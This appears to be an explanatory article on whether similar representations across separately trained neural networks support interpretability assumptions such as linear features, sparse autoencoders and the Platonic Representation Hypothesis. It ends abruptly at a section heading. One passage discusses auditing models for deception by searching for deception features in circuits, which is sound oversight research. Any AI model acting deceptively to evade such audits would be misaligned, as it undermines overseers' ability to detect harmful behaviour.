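# Convergent Representations Across Neural Networks as Evidence for the Assumptions of Interpretability

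## What do interpretability methods assume, and how could convergence support it?

Convergent representations are similarities in the way separately trained neural networks encode the same inputs. Researchers have reported them between networks that differ in architecture, size and training data, and even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is the stronger claim that such networks are converging to one shared statistical model of reality. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, and much of it starts from assumptions about the form in which networks store information. If networks build their internal states out of certain basic units, one might expect different networks to arrive at the same units, so convergence looks like evidence that the units exist.

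### Layers, activations and features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, one per neuron. The whole list for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. These lists are long. For example, among the language models compared in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), Pythia-70m has six layers of 512 numbers each, and Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of 3,584.

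Single neurons rarely have a clear meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A feature need not correspond to a single neuron.

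The term "feature" has proved hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that networks have discovered but people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. The word "reliably" implies convergence across networks, since a property that only one network in a hundred represented would hardly count as a feature under this definition.

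### Directions, sparsity and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that a representation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is the strength with which it is present. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect linearity. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but not if the network stores it non-linearly. The hypothesis covers only how activations represent features, and the features themselves can be arbitrarily non-linear functions of the raw input.

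Sparsity is the assumption that only a few features are active on any one input. As an example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned about several of them, though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens (words or fragments of words).

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored along such directions interfere with each other, because each active feature looks a little like several others. To see when networks use superposition despite this interference, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network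 kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but the researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and five features arranged as the pentagon, with the invented labels below. An input that is in French (strength 2) and is a question (strength 1) gives the activation $2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.31, 0.95) = (2.31, 0.95)$. To read a feature back, a later neuron takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

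| Feature | Direction | True strength | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1.00, 0.00) | 2 | 2.31 |
| Question | (0.31, 0.95) | 1 | 1.62 |
| Legal text | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | −1.31 |
| Computer code | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0 | −2.43 |
| Verse | (0.31, −0.95) | 0 | −0.19 |

If the neuron sets negative readings to zero, as a common non-linear function does, only the French and Question readings remain. Both are too high because of interference. The scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. If French, Legal text and Computer code were all present at strength 1, the activation would be (−0.62, 0), and the French reading would be negative.

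The same activation, (2.31, 0.95), is also the sum of Question at about 4.23 and Verse at about 3.23. Both accounts use two features, and the activation alone doesn't determine which is right. An analyst could prefer the first because its strengths add up to 3, compared with about 7.5 for the second, but would be assuming that a smaller total is better.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know a real network's directions in advance, so they train a small second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form. An encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a list of $m$ numbers called latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. It computes $f = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc})$, where $\sigma$ makes every latent zero or positive. A decoder then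 reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x} = W^{dec}f + b^{dec}$. Each latent's direction is a column of $W^{dec}$, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$, sometimes with an additional term. The first term measures reconstruction error and the second penalises latent activity, so a larger $\lambda$ favours sparsity over accuracy. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size $m$ before training.

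After training, only a handful of latents are active on a given token, and their directions add up to something close to the original activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, therefore treats the activation as "explained" by the active latents and calls the latents features. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the text that activates it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), latent 556 responds mostly to apostrophes, and other selected latents respond only to full stops, to the word "the" or to newlines. Labelling the whole dictionary this way produces what reads like an inventory of the layer. But the same study found two more apostrophe latents, active in different contexts such as "we'll" and "don't", so the inventory has three entries where a reader might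 have expected one.

### Canonical features and the complete list

Asking how many apostrophe features there really are makes sense only if the network has a definite set of basic units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members splits into smaller ones. Canonical features would be the same whatever the tool, its random seed or its dictionary size. To see how an SAE can miss them, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features in all. A small SAE may learn one latent for each feature. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because representing a blue square with one active latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations, but only the small one is atomic. Leask and colleagues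 conclude from their experiments on real language models that SAEs do not find canonical units.

The definition matters in practice for safety auditing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that people who cannot see a model's internal mechanisms cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour such as deception, and so struggle to rule it out. Elhage and colleagues propose an ambitious audit that would identify every feature and then check the list, so that an auditor could say "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature". They add that this is the wrong claim to aim for, since any model that represents the world will represent deception in it. A better claim, they suggest, would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular computations. Both claims are about *all* the features of some kind. If the dictionary lacks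 a latent for one of those features, the search will miss it, and the auditor will have learned only about the dictionary. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) likewise hopes that a complete set of features could give safety researchers something to enumerate over, but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that cataloguing a network's features requires assuming much more than the evidence supports. He distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything that way. He considers the weak form well supported, but a catalogue of features has to assume the strong form, and finding many more linear features does little to support that. For instance, a chess-playing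 network might follow the rule for moving knights through a range of heuristics, with no "knight rule" direction anywhere, and an inventory of directions would omit the rule. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that SAEs are now more useful for exploration than for finding ground truth.

### Universality

Olah and colleagues gave the idea of convergence its standard form in interpretability. Their essay, written when they worked at OpenAI, makes three deliberately speculative claims, modelled on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. They hold that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, and that weights connect features into circuits. The third claim is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (Schwann's own third claim, they note,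 turned out to be horribly wrong.)

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also found high-low frequency detectors in all four. These respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, and probably help to find the edges of objects. Such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365 instead of the more usual ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and they raised a difficulty that still applies to larger comparisons. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures, so two units can be highly correlated without representing the same feature.

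They wrote that circuits research could survive without universality, though not if the other two claims were false. Universality instead determines what kind of research is worth doing. They asked the reader to imagine biology in a world where every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles, so that studying one species taught nothing about the next. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular social importance and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah later described the benefit as saved labour, since work on one model would carry over to others.

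Researchers now also use universality to argue that features are real. One reason Elhage and colleagues give for treating features as more than arbitrary functions of the input is that the same features form reliably across models. This use of universality requires stronger evidence.

### Levels of sharing

Two networks can be "similar" in several senses, which run roughly from weak to strong.

| What the networks share | What that means | What may still differ |
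|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | The inputs closest to a given input are the same in both | How far apart unrelated groups of inputs lie |
| Distances | Inputs far apart in one network are far apart in the other | Whether one representation can be computed from the other |
| A space up to a linear map | One fixed matrix turns the first network's representations into the second's | Which directions each network uses as units |
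| Individual directions | Particular features in one have counterparts in the other | How many features have no counterpart |
| A whole set of units | Every unit in one has a partner in the other | Whether the units are atomic, and whether anything is missing from both lists |

Evidence for one level does not establish the next. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) uses a statistical model to show how networks can agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the larger geometry. Inputs that share many attributes end up close together in every good network, but each network weights the attributes differently and represents them in different directions. The order of the levels is not strict in one place, because perfect agreement in all distances would already fix the space up to a rotation, whereas a linear map may stretch the space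 and change the distances. However, real comparisons find only partial agreement, and a moderate correlation between distances does not guarantee that a linear map relates the spaces.

For interpretability, the most important gap is between a shared space and shared directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could multiply a model's word embeddings by any random invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow. Every number in the embeddings would change, but the model would behave identically. Comparisons between networks therefore have to allow for a linear map, which discards information about which directions each network uses as units. Reading out a direction does not show that the network uses it as a unit either. Olah describes a layer of a vision model that has detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but none yet for a dog's head. A linear probe, a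 simple classifier trained on the activations, will still find an excellent "dog head" direction there, because these parts together predict the head.

Lan and colleagues hypothesize that the SAE features of two language models may differ individually while the spaces they span match after a rotation. Before scoring the match, they pair features that fire on the same tokens and drop pairs that share no keyword among their most activating tokens, because they do not expect every feature to have a partner. A high score on the remaining pairs would be encouraging for transferring a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) from one model to another, but it would be of little use to an auditor who needs a complete list of features.

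### What convergence would have to show

Convergence supports an assumption only so far as convergence would be less likely if the assumption were false. Bayes's rule makes this exact. For an assumption $A$ and an observed convergence $C$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(\text{not } A \mid C)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

Suppose someone thinks the assumption is 50% likely to be true. If they would expect convergence with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, seeing convergence should raise their confidence to 90%. If they would expect convergence with probability 0.8 even when the assumption is false, their confidence should rise only to about 53%, however similar the representations look.

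Most of the argument about convergence concerns the second probability, that networks would converge even if the assumption were false. Bangachev and colleagues propose that networks converge because the linear representation hypothesis is true and all networks encode, as sums of directions, the same sparse table of which objects have which attributes. If so, the first probability, that networks would converge if the assumption were true, is high. But two rival explanations suggest that networks would often converge without any such table.

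One alternative explanation for convergence is that the networks share data and objectives. Two language models trained on overlapping text to predict the next token learn much the same word statistics, so they would agree to some degree whatever form their internal units took. Bangachev and colleagues cite earlier work that found closer alignment between models with similar training objectives. Under this explanation, the similarity is real but comes from shared training, which weakens some assumptions more than others. Researchers could still reuse findings across today's language models, but they could not take convergence as a sign that networks have found the natural units of the world.

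The other rival explanation is that the similarity is an artifact of the metric or the tool. Some similarity scores rise with the width of a layer even for unrelated random data, and Bangachev and colleagues report an analysis in which the trend towards greater similarity in better models disappears on certain scores after controlling for width and depth. They doubt that the random-data explanation fits real representations, which are far from random. SAEs carry a separate risk because they are built to return a sparse sum of directions, whatever network they are trained on. If blue squares are common in the data that both models see, the sparsity term can produce matching "blue square" latents in both dictionaries although neither network uses "blue square" as a unit. Comparing the score with that of randomly paired latents, as Lan and colleagues do, guards against chance matches but not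 against this kind, since the two latents do fire on the same inputs.

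## How is the similarity of two networks measured?

Comparing a layer in one network with a layer in another by matching neurons in order fails, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the order of the activations but not the function the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks with different random starting weights to have the same information at the same position. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

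Comparing the relations among inputs avoids both problems. A researcher shows the same $n$ inputs to both networks and records, for each network, how similar every input's representation is to every other's. This gives one table per network, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the width of the layer. If "dog" lies close to "wolf" and far from "tram" in both networks, the two tables agree on those entries, even if the networks have no neuron in common. Neuroscientists used such tables to compare brain areas, individuals and species before machine learning researchers adopted them. The two networks can even receive different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with language models by pairing images with their captions.

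In the formulas below, $X$ is a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron of the first network, and $Y$ is the same for the second network. The rows $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two representations of input $i$. The columns are centred, meaning that each neuron's average over the inputs has been subtracted. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the identity

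$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)=\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The left side multiplies the two tables of dot products entry by entry. The right side adds up, apart from a constant factor, the squared covariance between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. Comparing the tables is therefore the same as comparing all pairs of neurons at once and keeping only the total. The total does not depend on whether each neuron has one clear partner or is weakly related to many.

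### What should a measure ignore?

Every measure ignores some differences between representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, since updated) lists six kinds of change that researchers commonly want a measure to ignore. Four are simple: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole space, multiplying everything by one positive number, and adding the same vector to every representation. The other two, invertible linear maps and affine maps, are broader. An invertible linear map can also stretch the space in some directions and squeeze it in others, and an affine map is an invertible linear map followed by a shift.

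Researchers disagree mainly about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues, who developed one of the measures below, argued in 2017 that it should, because a network's next layer can undo such a map, as in the example of the word embeddings multiplied by a random matrix. Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. One is that such a measure becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. An invertible linear map can then move any set of linearly independent points to any other such set, so all representations of that kind receive the same score. A comparison on 3,000 sentences would have this problem for Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 3,584 neurons.

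Their other objection is that stretching the activations affects training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large directions of variation. A measure that ignores all linear maps discards this information. But they argue that rotating the activations by a fixed amount would not change how a network trains, on average, at least if its random starting weights favour no direction.

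### Five common measures

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products, each read as one long list:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either space or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but applying a general linear map can change it.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances in place of dot products. The researcher lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists:

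$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|,\ \|y_i-y_j\|\big).$$

Versions differ in the kind of distance and correlation. With the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, RSA ignores rotations, shifts and overall scale.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_* .$$

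Here $Q$ is the rotation, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both matrices to total size 1, so the result does not depend on overall scale and ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), the measure of Raghu and colleagues, works in two steps. It keeps only the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, that together explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 99%. Then it looks for the weighted sum of the first network's activations and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It records that correlation, $\rho_1$, looks for the next best pair uncorrelated with those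 already found, and so on. The score is the average

$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i ,$$

where $p$ is the smaller of the two numbers of kept components. Since the weighted sums are free, the score ignores every invertible linear map that leaves the kept components spanning the same subspace.

Mutual kNN uses only the identity of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. Let $S_i$ be the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $T_i$ the set in the second. The score is the number of neighbours that the networks share, divided by the $nk$ that they could share:

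$$\text{mKNN}=\frac{|S_1\cap T_1|+|S_2\cap T_2|+\dots+|S_n\cap T_n|}{nk}.$$

The distances themselves do not matter, so long as the same inputs remain the nearest.

| Measure | What it ignores | Level of sharing it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN | Rotation, scale, and any change in distances that keeps the same neighbours | Neighbours |
| RSA | Rotation, shift, overall scale | Distances |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, overall scale | Distances |
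| Procrustes distance | Rotation, and overall scale after normalisation | Distances |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear map that preserves the kept subspace | A space up to a linear map |

None of the five can test whether two networks share individual directions or a whole set of units.

### Mutual kNN by hand

Suppose each of two networks places six words on a line, using a single number per word, and let $k=2$.

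| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | dog, car | 1 |
| car | 10 | 9 | van, tram | van, wolf | 1 |
| van | 12 | 10 | car, tram | car, wolf | 1 |
| tram | 15 | 30 | van, car | van, car | 2 |

The networks share 9 of 12 possible neighbours, so mutual kNN is 0.75. If "tram" moves from 30 to 300 in network B, no word's two nearest neighbours change, so mutual kNN stays at 0.75. RSA, computed with Pearson correlation, falls from 0.61 to 0.35.

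A score of 0.75 also needs to be compared with a baseline, the score expected for unrelated representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that this baseline is $k/(n-1)$ for mutual kNN, which is 0.4 here but would be only about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs and $k=10$. CKA's baseline grows with layer width, so some researchers now use null calibration, which rescales scores so that zero is the level shuffled pairs would reach.

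### A rotated copy

In this example, the two networks carry the same information in different neurons. Network A has two neurons. Neuron 1 is +1 for French text and −1 for English, and neuron 2 is +1 for a question and −1 for a statement. The four combinations are equally common, so the two activations are independent and have equal variance. Network B's activations are A's rotated by 45 degrees: $b_1=(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b_2=(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$.

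| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| French question | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| French statement | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| English question | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| English statement | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

In both networks the four inputs form a square with sides of length 2. The six pairwise distances are the same in both networks, so RSA is 1. Each input has the same two nearest neighbours in both networks, the inputs that share one attribute with it, so mutual kNN with $k=2$ is also 1.

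CKA is 1 as well, which follows from the identity between tables and neurons. Each neuron of B has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with both neurons of A (one of the four correlations is negative). The four squared correlations are 0.5 each and add up to 2. If B were an exact copy of A, they would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, which also add up to 2, so CKA is the same in both cases. The Procrustes distance is 0 and SVCCA is 1.

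But B's neurons respond to different things than A's. B's neuron 1 is high for French statements, low for English questions and zero otherwise, and neuron 2 separates French questions from English statements. An analyst who labelled the neurons of each network would therefore produce two different lists. The scores would be the same if B were A rotated by any angle.

A perfect score on a rotation-invariant measure is therefore no evidence that any particular direction is special, because the score is equally probable whether the networks share the directions they use as units or only the space. A direction may still be special for reasons these measures don't capture. For instance, later layers may read from it, or the non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately may favour the neurons' own axes. Detecting this requires a measure that depends on the axes. In 2015, Li and colleagues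 paired each neuron in one network with one in the other to make the correlations as large as possible. In the example, the average correlation of the best pairs is 0.71, compared with 1 for an exact copy.

### Testing the measures against known answers

A measure can have the right invariances in theory and still give misleading scores on real networks. To check for this, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA at most 15.1%. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure they tried did much better than chance.

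Their analysis also showed that a high CKA may reflect agreement on only a small part of the space. In the next-to-last layer, which had 64 neurons, the two networks' representations agreed on a subspace of only about ten dimensions, and the networks had ten classes to tell apart.

Ding and colleagues say that a measure of similarity should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. They tested CKA, the Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a relative of SVCCA that gives more weight to the correlated directions that matter most for the activations. On BERT, a language model from 2018, PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed used in training. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of a copy trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network.

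CKA had the opposite fault. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the result was measured as further from the original than a separately trained BERT was. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point a linear probe that judged whether film reviews were positive had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance reached its threshold with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

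They then built a benchmark from these intuitions. For each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and tested whether the others' distance from it, under a given measure, increased with their loss of accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of the language tests, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| What varied, and the accuracy in question | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
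|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed; judging film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed; judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; sentence pairs built to defeat shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, but all the measures did poorly in the last two rows. Networks can score as similar on ordinary data and still handle unusual data differently.

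CKA's blind spot follows from its formula. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it in terms of principal components as

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,(u^X_i\cdot u^Y_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along component $i$ and $u_i$ is that component's pattern over the inputs. The variances multiply, so a component with ten times the variance of another counts about a hundred times as much when both networks have it. Suppose a representation has one component with variance 10 and ten with variance 1, and someone deletes the ten small ones. Half the total variance and ten of the eleven components are gone, but CKA between the original and the remnant is still 0.95. The normalised Procrustes distance is 0.59 on its scale from 0 to 2, a clear difference. *Differentiable Optimization of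 Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves a similar point for changes to a single component, where CKA depends on the square of that component's variance while a score closely related to the Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

CKA can also be low when two representations differ only in ways that don't affect the network's output. Suppose a representation has ten components of variance 1, and we add an eleventh direction that the next layer does not use. Half the inputs are at +3 along this direction and the other half are at −3, with the halves chosen to be otherwise alike. The network's output does not change, but the CKA between the old and new representations is 0.33.

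Two papers show that similarity scores can understate how alike two networks are. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that strong irrelevant noise suppresses CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that rescaling some features, duplicating them or adding redundant ones can lower the score of two networks that align exactly by the paper's own definition. It proposes removing these freedoms before computing the score, so that exact alignment guarantees a perfect score.

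A CKA value, whether high or low, is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Misleadingly high values are the bigger problem for the argument about convergence, because two networks may match on a few large components and little else.

### Simple features dominate the scores

The large components would matter less if they were representative of what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks whose features they knew in advance. They trained a small network to give two separate answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly. Each answer determined one output, so both had the same role.

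In the network's last layer before the output, one could predict over 50% of the variance in the activations from the easy feature's value alone, but only about 5% from the hard feature's. A plot of the activations' two largest principal components showed two clusters, split entirely by the easy feature.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare networks trained on an easy task, a hard task, or both. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look especially similar even to each other. With several tasks, networks that had learned only hard features resembled networks that had learned only easy ones more than they resembled one another. So the networks with the most similar representations did not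 always compute the most similar functions.

CKA has the same distortion. Suppose a representation has one direction for the easy feature, with variance 10, and one for the hard feature, with variance 1. Its CKA is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature, although the representation contains both features in full.

Part of the bias arises because networks learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the representation. When the researchers trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the bias seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of P and Q" as "P or Q, but not both", or as "P without Q, or Q without P", and the intermediate steps produce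 different activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers pretrained the hard feature and also counted every pattern of its inputs.

They found similar biases in Transformers and in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. They also found a bias toward features that are more common in the training data. But the architecture, training method and task can shift or reverse the bias, and their controlled tasks are much simpler than language. The 2025 paper cites concurrent work that observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data, so the effect is less likely to be limited to toy networks.

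This complicates the case for convergence, because any two competent networks will probably learn the simplest and most common properties of their data, whatever their objective, and these properties dominate the scores. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI models of very different design match brain recordings about equally well. They also warn that neuroscientists often treat the agreement between two people's brains as the ceiling for a model's score, but if two systems compute an important feature in incompatible ways, the ceiling leaves that feature out. The same caution applies when researchers compare the agreement between vision and language models with the same-modality ceiling, which is the agreement between two good models of the same kind of data.

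### Which similarity?

No one has a general answer to how similar two networks really are, so *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark updated in 2025, tests similarity measures on cases where the answer is reasonably clear. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets covering images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether differences between representations track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use networks, or layers, that should differ by construction.

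In one such test, the researchers train groups of networks on partly random labels, so some groups must memorise what others can learn. Another test adds an artificial clue that reveals the correct label more reliably for some groups than for others, so the groups learn to depend on it to different degrees. A good measure should rate networks within a group as more similar than networks from different groups. The test with the clue is the most relevant to interpretability because it checks whether a measure can detect that two networks use different features. It still cannot show whether they store those features along the same directions. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in predictions may arise in the final classifier rather than in the representation.

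You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that mutual kNN and CKA differ in more than being "local" and "global" measures, as researchers often describe them. Mutual kNN depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on the numerical strength of the relations. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that, like mutual kNN, compares only which inputs are related. For each network, it links all the inputs into one connected tree with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

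In the six-word example, the shortest tree joins each word to the next one along the line. Both networks place the words in the same order, so the trees share all five links and the score is 1, although mutual kNN is 0.75 and RSA only 0.61. These scores measure different kinds of similarity, so anyone claiming convergence has to say which one they rely on. Huh and colleagues used mutual kNN in their experiments, so their evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is mainly about shared neighbours, the weakest level of sharing.

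## What is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and what was its evidence?

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They claim that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and must infer the objects that cast them. The shadows correspond to training data. A photograph and its caption both come from the same event, so a network that models either kind of data well enough should recover something about the event.

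The hypothesis is that good networks come to represent the world in similar ways, and that they do so by converging on a model of the reality behind the data. Bansal and colleagues called the first claim the "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the second, because networks could also become alike by learning the habits of the people who took the photographs and wrote the text.

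The second claim has consequences that the first lacks. If every modality leads to the same model, images should help train language models, and text should help train vision models. Huh and colleagues also suggest that language models should make fewer false statements as they get larger, provided that their training data are varied and informative enough.

Gyges, in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, defends a much stronger reading, in which the world has exactly one correct and complete representation and every system approaches it as it takes in more information. Gyges reports that one of the 2024 authors did not mean to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism" and chose the name because the theory recalled Plato's cave. Gyges also argues that the similarity between vision and language models is too strong to be a coincidence. That may be right, but it only rules out the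 possibility that the networks have nothing in common. They could still have partly similar representations without approaching a single true one.

### Seventy-eight vision models

The first experiment compared 78 vision models with one another. Seventeen were Vision Transformers trained by various methods, such as classifying labelled photographs or filling in hidden patches. Another 60 were ResNets, an older convolutional design, trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones. The last was an untrained ResNet with random weights.

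Huh and colleagues measured competence with VTAB, a set of 19 image classification tasks. They trained linear probes on each model's representations and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then showed every model the same 1,000 images from Places-365, a dataset of scenes, and computed mutual kNN with $k=10$ for pairs of models.

Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks in the VTAB benchmark had more similar representations, while weak models varied more. The trend held for different network designs and objectives, but the sample was uneven. The 60 ResNets differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on VTAB and also represent photographs unusually, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competence from that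 of training on photographs.

### Vision models and language models

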